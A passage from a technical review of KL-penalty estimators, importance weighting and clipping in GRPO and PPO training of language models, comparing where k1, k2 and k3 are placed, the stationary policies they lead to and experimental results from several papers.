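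This can change the final policy. Suppose the first token picks method A or method B, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and the second token gives the answer. Under π_ref, the answer is right 20% of the time after A and 80% of the time after B. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum almost always answers correctly after either method, but it picks A with a probability of only 0.2, because making the answer reliable requires a KL of 1.61 after A and 0.22 after B. A token-level loss with the correct gradient at each token makes both methods just as reliable, but it leaves the probability of A at 0.4996, because the first token's loss term leaves out the KL that A will require later.

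Kezhao Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent when the whole response is treated as one action. The equivalence does not hold when k2 is computed token by token, as is usual, because the loss then omits the later terms that k1 in the reward includes.

Using k3 in the loss is worse. Each token's gradient is that of a forward KL, but the policy being trained generates the preceding text, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would sample that text from π_ref. Tang and Munos conclude that the sum of these per-token gradients isn't even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

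Computing k3 once for the whole response doesn't solve the problem, because u is then a product over all the tokens and can be extremely large. This problem arises with diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right and so lack simple token-by-token probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) rejects k3 for these models because of its exponential term and uses k2 instead, a choice it supports with an ablation on Sudoku puzzles.

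*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the later terms in GRPO. Its method, FRPO, computes the usual group advantage from the rewards, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. This requires no critic and no extra pass through either model. On mathematical problems with the paper's main large model, FRPO raised pass@16, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts. It also kept the policy closer to π_ref than the usual loss terms did.

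They add the sum after GRPO has normalised the advantages, and argue that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalisation would distort the objective. This is true of their target, the arcsine objective. The argument is weaker for the exact objective, because in a large group, dividing reward minus penalty by its standard deviation multiplies the prompt's exact gradient by a positive number, so the gradient is still zero at π*. However, the division amplifies noise near π*, as whitening does in PPO. This may have contributed to the collapse that Yao and colleagues report when they put the penalty in the reward.

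### Summing over the vocabulary

k1, k2 and k3 all use only the token that the policy happened to sample. Both models also give probabilities for every other token at that position, and Amini and colleagues use them. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary. It then adds these divergences along the response. They call it Rao-Blackwellised, after the theorem that replacing an estimate with its average given part of the data never increases its variance. The result is unbiased, is never negative and never has a higher variance than k1. In the two-answer question, where the response is a single choice, it gives the divergence exactly from one sample. In long responses some noise remains, because the preceding text is still a sample.

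The sum over the vocabulary also removes one of the problems with the loss. It contains π explicitly as the weight on each token, so automatic differentiation includes the parameters' effect on that weight and gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token. This gradient still omits the effect on later tokens, as Tang and Munos point out for any exact token-level loss. An algorithm can include that effect by multiplying each token's ∇log π by the sum of the later divergences. The main drawback is memory use, since the algorithm has to handle a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. In Amini and colleagues' experiments on controlling the sentiment of generated text, their gradient estimator made training more stable than the ordinary sampled one, and the resulting models were more often among those with the best trade-off between reward and KL.

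### The missing importance weight

The gradients above assume samples from the current policy π, so samples from π_old need a correction. PPO multiplies the whole advantage, including the KL penalty, by the token's importance ratio w = π/π_old. GRPO's formula applies this ratio to the advantage but not to the separate KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) identifies this as an error and proposes multiplying k3 by w.

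The correction does more than adjust for old samples. Since w depends on the parameters, differentiating the product gives

∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇log π + w · (1 − u) · ∇log π = −w · log u · ∇log π.

The first term after the first equals sign is the sampling half of the gradient, which k3 in the loss otherwise lacks. The u terms cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient for that token. This works even with one update per batch, when w equals 1, because the gradient of w isn't zero. But the software must differentiate w. If it treats w as a constant, only the forward-KL half remains.

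Old samples also make plain k3 less stable. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 under both π_ref and π_old, and updates have since reduced it to 0.02. Then u = 5 and w = 0.2. Plain k3 multiplies the token's ∇log π by −4, while the corrected version multiplies it by −0.32. Fresh samples would partly offset the large multiplier because the token would appear only 2% of the time, but it appears 10% of the time in the old batch. As the token's current probability approaches zero, its average contribution under plain k3 grows without limit, while its contribution under the corrected version goes to zero.

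DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO with plain k3, has since adopted the correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives these unbounded multipliers as the reason, because they produce noisy updates that accumulate, degrade the model's later samples and destabilise training. The same report says a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better on some tasks, such as mathematics.

The weight w covers a single token, so the ratios of earlier tokens and the effect on later ones are still missing. Shah and colleagues note that a full correction would need the ratio for the whole response, which has high variance.

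Zhang and colleagues build a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG) from such corrected losses, with versions for the forward and the reverse KL. One set differentiates the loss directly, and the other (RPG-REINFORCE) treats the multiplier of ∇log π as a constant. They trained models on mathematics problems with a context of about 8,000 tokens and reported each run's best score, in per cent:

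| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, forward KL | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.8 | 52.1 |

RPG's large lead over GRPO doesn't show how much the importance weight contributes, because the RPG runs also used DAPO's dynamic sampling, a penalty for overlong responses and different clipping, and periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. Neither direction of the KL was consistently better, as the forward KL did better on AIME 2024 and the reverse KL on AIME 2025. This is less surprising given that regular resets keep the reference policy close to the model, which makes the two divergences similar.

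### Tests with a known exact gradient

Tang and Munos compared gradient estimates with the exact gradient on a problem with 100 possible answers. As they increased the number of samples, the error of the correct estimate kept falling, while the errors of the estimates obtained by putting k1 or k3 in the loss levelled off.

They then removed the reward and tried to bring a distant policy back to π_ref. Putting k3 in the loss worked, but more slowly than using the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the divergence increased, probably because the updates were pure noise, so the policy drifted at random. When they added random rewards, k3 in the loss moved the policy to the optimum for a forward-KL penalty instead of π*. More samples brought it closer to that optimum but no closer to π*.

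Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on sequences. Their two-parameter model generates strings of zeros and ones, where the probability of the next digit depends on how many ones came before. They compared the average gradient estimate with the exact gradient in 200 trials of 1,000 sequences. Only k1 in the reward had a low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest. These small tests leave little doubt about the mathematics, but it is less clear whether the bias matters for language models.

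### Tests on language models

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 training questions in MATH, with a reward for matching the correct answer. They plotted training reward against KL(π‖π_ref). Using k3 in the loss gave a similar curve to using the correct token-level gradient, both at β = 0.001 and at other values of β. Using k1 in the loss led to the highest KL for a given reward, as expected without an effective penalty.

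They found a large difference when they used the KL for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The 8-billion-parameter model generated responses and was trained only to reduce its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter model. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Including the effect on later tokens sped up learning, and reducing the variance of that estimate sped it up further. This is the clearest evidence from language models that the omitted terms matter. It doesn't show why k3 failed, because far from π_ref its gradient has both a different direction and very high variance, and either could be the cause.

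Shah and colleagues compared four configurations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt and β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient with fresh samples | Fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable | Stable |
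| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the wrong signs in the two-answer example. The penalty makes some rare tokens rarer, which raises their k3 and therefore their penalty the next time the policy samples them. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

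k1 in the loss was less predictable. Qwen trained normally at β = 0.05 but became unstable at β = 1, and Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. Kezhao Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between k1 in the loss and no penalty at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO at β = 0.5, with eight responses per prompt and one update per batch.

The size of β relative to the advantages may explain the disagreement. Putting k1 in the loss subtracts β from each advantage. With a 0/1 reward, RLOO's advantages can't exceed 1, so at β = 1 none of them stays positive. Each sampled response's term in the gradient then either lowers that response's probability or has no effect, and the gradient is right only on average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation allows advantages of up to 2.65 in a group of eight, so subtracting a β of 0.5 matters less.

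Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Both models therefore did better on both subject areas with k1 in the reward, but the results do not consistently show that the correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

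Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores both halves of the gradient, so even k3 gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places worked best on the science questions, using k1 in the reward worked best on mathematics, and every configuration with the correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. This makes it unlikely that k3 has a general defect as an estimate. Its performance depends on the average gradient that its placement produces.

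Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH behaved the same way with a delay of 10, and k1 in the reward again led to better scores on every evaluation.

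None of the four configurations has the correct gradient when samples are this old. The two that worked are the ones whose penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref when samples are fresh, so a pull in roughly the right direction seems to matter more for stability than an exact gradient.

Kezhao Liu and colleagues also compared k2 and k3 as terms in the loss, at β = 0.5. With k2, the policy stayed closer to π_ref, its entropy was slightly higher (meaning more varied output), and reward and response length varied less. Their analysis predicts the closer distance, because k3's multiplier can't exceed 1 however far a token's probability has risen. The comparison covers one small model at one value of β, which is large for GRPO.

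### Whether distance from the reference explains the results

Tang and Munos suggest that the choice of gradient matters only once the policy is far from π_ref, and the mathematics supports this. When a token's probability is within 10% of its reference value, −log u and 1 − u differ by about 5% at most. The omitted effect on later tokens is also small, because a divergence grows with the square of the change in probabilities, while a token's own log-ratio grows in proportion to the change. However, small divergences can add up over a long response.

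The policy's distance from π_ref accounts well for the problem with 100 answers and for the contrast between the MATH runs and distillation, but less easily for Shah and colleagues' results. They used values of β 50 to 1,000 times the 0.001 that Tang and Munos plotted. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to π_ref and make the choice of gradient matter less, yet Shah and colleagues found a larger difference than Tang and Munos did.

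The two groups may have reached different conclusions because they compared different things. Tang and Munos compared rewards at the same KL. If k3 in the loss were only a stronger or weaker penalty, the policy would move along the same curve of reward against KL at a different speed, and their plot would show no difference. Shah and colleagues compared final scores at the same β, which reveals differences in strength.

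In Shah and colleagues' experiments, raising β lowered the scores of both stable configurations, and in a separate test of predicting code inputs and outputs, training without a penalty worked best. Any configuration that constrained the policy less would therefore have tended to score higher. Consistent with this, policies trained with k1 in the reward had a larger forward KL from π_ref and lower entropy. But k3 in the loss directly reduces the forward KL, which biases that comparison in its favour, and Shah and colleagues say that neither forward KL nor entropy explains the gap in performance. Plotting the scores against KL(π‖π_ref) for each β would help to separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its direction.

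Average distance could also be the wrong measure. A policy can be close to π_ref on nearly every token and still make a few tokens a hundred times less likely than π_ref does, and k3 in the loss gives those tokens very large gradients when they appear. Tang and Munos's reward curves measure only performance on the training task, so they wouldn't necessarily show this kind of damage on other subjects.

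### Whether k3 in the loss is a bug

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. Zhang and colleagues treat the forward KL as one of several legitimate choices, provided the loss is derived for it. Tang and Munos are right if the aim is to maximise the exact objective, because k3 in the loss gives the wrong gradient and more samples don't correct it. But k3 in the loss does work for keeping a model near its starting point. It stayed stable in all of Shah and colleagues' main comparisons, and DeepSeek used it to train strong models.

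It is harder to defend as a deliberate design. A forward KL would be a clear objective for a single choice, but the token-level version doesn't correspond to any standard divergence over a whole response. Shah and colleagues add that when updates aren't the gradient of any function, nothing guarantees stable behaviour near the point where training should settle. DeepSeek also describes instability with older samples, which is a more practical objection.

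The alternatives require little extra work. The training code already computes w for the advantage, so multiplying k3 by w adds almost no computation and gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token. To include the effect on later tokens, the code can either keep a running sum of log-ratios, as in FRPO, or put k1 in the reward, an option available in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

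## The policy GRPO settles on

The standard-deviation scaling and the forward-KL gradient both change the policy that GRPO settles on. Together they can make that policy answer correctly more or less often than the exact optimum, depending on β. Vojnovic and Yun derive it by finding GRPO's stationary policies, which are the policies that its expected update would leave unchanged.

### The stationary condition

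The derivation treats each response as a single choice and lets the policy assign any probabilities to the responses. It also sets the sampling policy equal to the current policy and ignores the clip, which has no effect if the update steps are small enough.

Let A(y) be the average advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from π, and let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). GRPO then multiplies ∇log π(y), on average, by

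A(y) − β(1 − u).

The second term comes from differentiating k3 in the loss. If the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, the expected update is zero only when this multiplier is the same for every response the policy still produces. That common value must be zero, because A(y) and 1 − u both average to zero under π. Setting the multiplier to zero and rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − x), where x = A(y)/β.

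With the exact KL gradient, −log u would replace 1 − u, and the solution would be proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(x). GRPO's factor, 1/(1 − x), is nearly equal to exp(x) when x is close to 0. At x = 0.9, GRPO's factor is 10 and exp(x) is about 2.5. At x = −10, they are about 0.09 and 0.00005. GRPO's factor therefore raises the probability of very good responses more than the exponential does, and lowers that of very bad ones much less.

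The exact optimum, which standard RLHF aims for, is a weighted geometric average of π_ref, with weight 1, and a distribution proportional to exp(r), with weight 1/β. If the right answer's odds under π_ref are 1,000 times lower, its odds at the optimum are also 1,000 times lower. GRPO's solution doesn't scale this way, because x depends on the final policy. A right answer's advantage is large while the answer is rare and shrinks as it becomes common.

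This puts a lower limit on the success rate. Probabilities are positive, so x must be below 1, and the right answer has to become common enough for its advantage to fall below β. In the two-answer question, as long as π_ref(a) isn't zero, π(a) must be at least 1 − β with groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) in the limit of large groups. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy answers correctly once in a million attempts. The exact optimum answers correctly about 2% of the time, while GRPO's stationary policy answers correctly at least 90% of the time with groups of two and at least 99% with large groups.

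Responses with equal rewards have equal advantages, so GRPO keeps them in the proportions they had under π_ref, as the exact optimum does. So the answer a can still represent all the right answers to a question.

### Groups of two and large groups

With two responses per group, each advantage is the sign of the difference in reward, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. A(y) is the probability that y beats another response from the policy, minus the probability that it loses. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this matches the preference term in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of a competing policy.

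Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The exact optimum gives them probabilities of 0.424, 0.420 and 0.156, so the first two are almost equally likely. GRPO with groups of two gives 0.577, 0.239 and 0.184, and would give the same probabilities if the middle reward were 0.01.

If the rewards are noisy, the size of the difference matters indirectly, because it affects how often the better answer scores higher. With two answers, the stationary policy depends on β divided by the margin, which is the probability that the better answer scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. If a scores higher than b 75% of the time and lower 25% of the time, the margin is 0.5, so the penalty is effectively twice as strong as it would be if a always scored higher.

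In large groups, the stationary condition becomes

x = ( r(y) − average reward ) / (βσ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. GRPO therefore acts as if β were multiplied by σ. With a 0/1 reward, σ is 0.5 when the policy is right half the time and 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time. The penalty thus becomes weaker relative to the reward as the policy concentrates on right answers. For a single question, the result is the policy that maximises 2·arcsin√p − β·KL(π_ref‖π), which combines the arcsine objective with a forward-KL penalty.

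### Solving the two-answer question

In the two-answer question, let p be π(a). A stationary policy must balance the gradients of the reward and the penalty with respect to the log-odds of a:

- Groups of two: p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.2)
- Large groups: √(p(1 − p)) = β(p − 0.2)

Both become quadratic equations with one valid solution. For groups of eight, we can solve the corresponding equation numerically by averaging over the possible numbers of right answers.

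| Policy | π(a) at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.405 | 0.9998 | 1 − 6×10⁻¹¹ |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 0.447 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 0.640 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| GRPO, large groups | 0.670 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

At β = 1 GRPO goes past the exact optimum, and at β = 0.1 it stops short. The row for groups of two shows the effect of the forward KL alone, since dividing by the standard deviation doesn't favour any success rate in groups of that size. At p = 0.405, the exact optimum for β = 1, the reward gradient is 0.241 and the forward-KL gradient is 0.205, so the policy keeps moving towards a. At p = 0.9998, the exact optimum for β = 0.1, the reward gradient is 0.0002 and the forward-KL gradient is 0.8, or 0.08 after multiplying by β, so the KL term pulls the policy back.

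The pull stays strong because the forward KL, unlike the reverse KL, has no upper limit in this question. For small β, the wrong answer has a probability of about 0.8β with groups of two and 0.64β² with large groups. At the exact optimum, its probability is about 4·exp(−1/β), which falls much faster as β decreases.

Dividing by the standard deviation always raises π(a) in this question, because σ can't exceed 0.5. This adds to the overshoot at β = 1 and reduces the shortfall at β = 0.1. As β increases, the shortfall becomes an overshoot at β ≈ 0.49 with groups of two and at β ≈ 0.20 with large groups. A single experiment therefore can't establish whether GRPO generally penalises drift from π_ref too little or too much.

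The sign also depends on the reference policy. In the one-in-a-million example, GRPO goes far past the exact optimum even at β = 0.1.

### The forward-KL optimum

Tang and Munos give the general solution for expected reward with a forward-KL penalty:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An algorithm can find it by binary search. This is the same 1/(1 − x) form, with λ equal to β plus the policy's average reward. In the two-answer question at β = 1, λ = 1.447 and π(a) = 0.2/0.447 = 0.447, as for GRPO with groups of two.

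In the test problem with 100 possible answers, k3 in the loss led to this optimum instead of π*. The test didn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it confirms the effect of the KL gradient but not GRPO's full stationary condition.

### Restoring the exact optimum

Vojnovic and Yun propose weighting k3 by the importance ratio, which corrects the KL gradient, and not dividing by the standard deviation. With both changes, GRPO maximises the exact objective, except that the reward is multiplied by 1 − 1/G. Using leave-one-out advantages removes this factor.

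Shah and colleagues note that k1 also gives the right token-level KL gradient when it is multiplied by the importance ratio. Yao and colleagues define an estimate called k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. With it, a developer can monitor the less noisy estimate and still train on an unbiased gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy. *What Broke & Why* says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL penalty wrong, and recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries ship the importance-weighted version.

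Correcting only the KL gradient can move the policy further from the exact optimum. The table shows where training from π_ref leads with large groups:

| KL gradient | Division by σ | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes (GRPO) | 0.670 | 0.745 | 0.994 |
| Forward | No | 0.447 | 0.512 | 0.922 |
| Reverse | Yes | 0.681 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | No (exact) | 0.405 | 0.466 | 0.9998 |

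At β = 0.8, the exact optimum is p = 0.466, but a policy with the corrected (reverse) KL and the old scaling goes all the way to p = 1. As p approaches 1, dividing by σ makes the reward gradient shrink like √(1 − p). The reverse-KL gradient shrinks faster, so the penalty is too weak to keep p below 1. The forward KL in GRPO's original form does keep p below 1, so the error in the KL gradient partly compensates for the scaling.

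At β = 1, the corrected version has two interior solutions, 0.681 and 0.935. The sign of the gradient shows that only the lower one attracts the policy, although Vojnovic and Yun describe such a pair as two maximisers. The update lowers p towards 0.681 between the two solutions and raises it towards 1 above 0.935. Training from π_ref therefore ends at 0.681 unless a large or noisy step carries the policy past 0.935. Below β ≈ 0.90, both interior solutions disappear and only the endpoint at 1 attracts the policy.

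The same equation describes the end point of Mroueh's repeated updates, apart from the small constant added to the variance. Mroueh also finds that the equation can have more than one solution.

The problem is smaller in practice because groups are finite. With groups of eight, the scaling can't raise a question's weight above √7, and our calculation for β = 1 gives a single solution at 0.625. With groups of 64, there is again a second solution, at about 0.998, which attracts policies that get above roughly 0.95. If a developer wants to change only one component, removing the scaling is safer in this example because it moves the policy towards the exact optimum at β = 1 and leaves one solution, but at β = 0.1 it increases the shortfall.

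### Responses of many tokens

The stationary condition applies to whole responses, but GRPO usually computes k3 for each token, so the formula is only an approximation for ordinary GRPO.

The earlier two-token example, in which method A leads to the right answer less often than method B under π_ref, illustrates the error. With groups of two and β = 0.1, the formula for whole responses gives A a probability of 0.23. If GRPO instead applies k3 to each token, that probability settles at 0.36. The overall success rates are much closer, at 0.952 and 0.960. The formula may therefore predict success rates better than it predicts how the policy reaches its answers.

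### Evidence from trained models

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may not reach the stationary policy for each one. Mroueh proves that if the differences between the network's policy and the ideal one add up to at most δ over all rounds, the final success rate is within 2δ of the ideal rate. The theorem assumes these errors stay small and doesn't show that they do in practice.

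*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test on language models. It studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for giving a different answer. Each response then affects the others' rewards, so the group mean is not a valid baseline. GRPO penalises a response for raising the others' rewards, which changes the stationary policy.

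In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B answered four-option questions with a single letter, so the researchers could read its exact probabilities. The options had rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a coefficient times the share of the group that gave a different answer. With a coefficient of 1 and groups of four, choosing the best option 54% of the time maximises average reward, but GRPO's predicted stationary policy chooses it 87.5% of the time. Across 12 runs of 500 steps with GRPO and related methods, the absolute errors in the four predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018. Versions that divided by the standard deviation, run with groups of four and eight, also came within 0.01 per option of numerical predictions.

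A second experiment trained the model to reproduce the distribution of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions, and tested it on 510 unseen questions. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured probabilities of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995. After 200 steps, the measured probabilities were on average 0.05 lower than predicted. One network can therefore come close to the predicted policies on many questions at once, at least when each response is a single letter.

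These runs had no KL penalty, so they support the stationary-policy method but don't test Vojnovic and Yun's formula. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations also drop the penalty by setting β to zero. With a 0/1 reward and no penalty, GRPO and the exact objective both favour always answering correctly on any single question, and the choice of KL gradient no longer matters.

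Gao and colleagues also checked the effect of clipping. At a stationary policy, the importance ratios stay at 1, so clipping has no effect. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, the absolute errors in the probabilities added up to at most 0.074. Clipping could still affect the path to a stationary policy and, if there are several, which one training reaches.

### Whether training lasts long enough

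*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noise-free GRPO as a selection process that moves probability from below-average answers to above-average ones. With ordinary gradient steps, this process is slow when the right answer is rare, because the policy seldom samples it. In the two-answer question with groups of two and β = 0.1, lowering the reference success rate from 0.2 to 0.001 lowers the stationary policy's success rate only from 0.922 to 0.900. But reaching 50% takes roughly 150 times as long, even if the policy follows the average gradient without noise.

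*VSPO* (2026) proves that GRPO without a penalty converges to the best answer much faster, at an exponential rate. Its proof uses an idealised update that changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, however rarely the policy gives that answer. Ordinary gradient steps don't have this property, so we can infer little from the result about how quickly a language model learns a rare answer.

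Mroueh's training run on GSM8K also stopped well short of the predicted success rates. The average gap shrank during training and then levelled off. The run lasted one pass through the training questions and sampled responses at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable tokens. Many groups probably contained nearly identical answers and gave little reward signal.

The predictions also assumed the exact reverse-KL gradient, but the run used TRL, one of the libraries that Tang and Munos say the faulty KL loss might affect. The shortfall is so large that the results can't show which KL gradient describes GRPO better.

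## Importance ratios and clipping

The stationary-policy analysis assumed that every update uses fresh samples. Most training runs make several updates on each batch, so they need importance ratios. The exact ratio is very noisy for long responses. PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which is less noisy but biased, and clip it to discourage large policy changes on one batch. Newer methods change the ratio, the clipping or both.

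### Why training reuses samples

A model writes a response one token at a time, so generating a batch takes at least as long as generating its longest response. Extra processors can write more responses in parallel, but they can't shorten this wait. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025) explains that developers therefore generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the policy on each. The importance ratio can differ from 1 even before the first update, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. This mismatch can make training collapse.

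### The ratio for the whole response

The unbiased correction multiplies a response's gradient by

W = π(y)/π_old(y) = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T,

where ρ_t is the importance ratio of token t and T is the number of tokens. To see how noisy this product is, suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that W averages 1, as an importance ratio must. The variance of W is then exp(Ts²) − 1:

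| Tokens | s = 0.01 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 54 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

With 10,000 tokens and s = 0.02, a typical token's probability has changed by only 2%, but half of the responses have a weight below 0.14 and a few have very large weights. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by 1 plus the variance of their weights, which makes 1,000 such responses about as useful as 18 fresh ones.

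Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that a simpler weight can rarely replace W in updates that apply one weight to each whole response, with samples from a fixed policy. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is stationary only if, at that policy, the weight is proportional to W for every response whose reward differs from the baseline. With the penalty inside the reward, the only alternative is to set the baseline to the constant value of reward minus penalty at π*, which makes every advantage there zero, so the weights no longer matter.

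This result is less restrictive when training keeps replacing π_old with the current policy, because every ratio returns to 1 once the policy settles.

### What a token's own ratio leaves out

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's gradient by ρ_t alone. They omit the ratios of the earlier tokens, which measure how much more or less often the current policy would reach this point, and the ratios of the later tokens, which affect the expected reward from this point on.

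In the earlier two-token example, the policy picks method A or B with equal probability and then gives an answer. Suppose updates have raised the probability of B to 0.6. The exact gradient now weights answers after B by 0.6 and answers after A by 0.4, but the old batch contains equal numbers of both, and the answer token's ratio doesn't correct this. The gradient for answers after B is therefore 17% too small, and the gradient for answers after A is 25% too large.

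Zheng, Lin and colleagues justify the token ratio as a first-order approximation. Write ρ_t as 1 + δ_t. Then

W = (1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T,

and differentiating the sum gives the token-level gradient. The approximation is exact when π equals π_old and good when the omitted products, such as δ_1δ_2, are negligible. There are about T²/2 such pairs, so long responses require much smaller changes per token.

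Suppose an answer is right only if every token is right, each token is right with probability 0.999, and an update removes all the errors. With 100 tokens, the success rate rises from 0.905 to 1, and the token-level approximation predicts a rise to 0.995. With 1,000 tokens, the success rate rises from 0.368 to 1, but the approximation predicts a rise to only 0.736.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities, or the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If D is the largest total variation after any prefix and ξ is the largest absolute reward, then

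actual improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

In the 1,000-token example, D is 0.001 and the bound allows an error of 2.0, whereas the actual error is 0.26. An improvement can't exceed 1 with a 0/1 reward, so the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.0007. For 10,000 tokens, D must be below 0.00007. Qi and colleagues also give a bound that grows only in proportion to the total variation summed over the response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds that grow as T^1.5 and as T, but both still depend on the largest divergence at any position, which token-by-token clipping can't control. The paper therefore proposes discarding any response that violates the limit.

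*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise, the cumulative token ratio, which multiplies the ratios up to and including token t. The paper describes it as unbiased, with less variance than the full ratio. It corrects for the changed prefix and gives an unbiased gradient if the token's advantage is correct for the current policy. If the advantage comes from the final reward of an old response, as in GRPO, some bias remains because the rest of the response was sampled from π_old.

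### PPO's clipped minimum

For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The table works this out for ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1 or −1:

| Advantage | Ratio | ρ · A | Clipped term | Minimum | Multiplier of ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
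| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

When the clipped term is the minimum and the ratio is outside the range, the objective is constant and its gradient is zero. This happens only if the token's probability has moved out of the range in the direction the advantage favours. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains, so the policy can correct the mistake. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves that GRPO's reward gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with each token weighted by either ρ or 0.

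The weight has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. If a token in a wrong answer has become ten times as probable since sampling, its gradient is multiplied by ten. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) lists these unequal weights among the causes of GRPO's instability.

### Why clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence

In the two-answer question, suppose π_old(a) = 0.2, the baseline is the expected reward of 0.2, and there is no KL penalty. When π(a) reaches 0.25, the right answer's ratio is 1.25, so the clip removes its gradient, which is 0.15 of the total 0.1875. The remaining 0.0375 comes from the wrong answer, whose ratio is still 0.94. Following this gradient lowers that answer's probability, which raises π(a) further. Repeated small updates on this batch stop only when the wrong answer's ratio falls to 0.8. By then π(a) is 0.36 and the right answer's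 ratio is 1.8, although the nominal limit is 1.2.

Clipping a token removes its gradient but doesn't pull its probability back towards π_old. One large step can take the token's ratio outside the clipping range, and updates for other tokens can move it further out because all tokens share the network's parameters.

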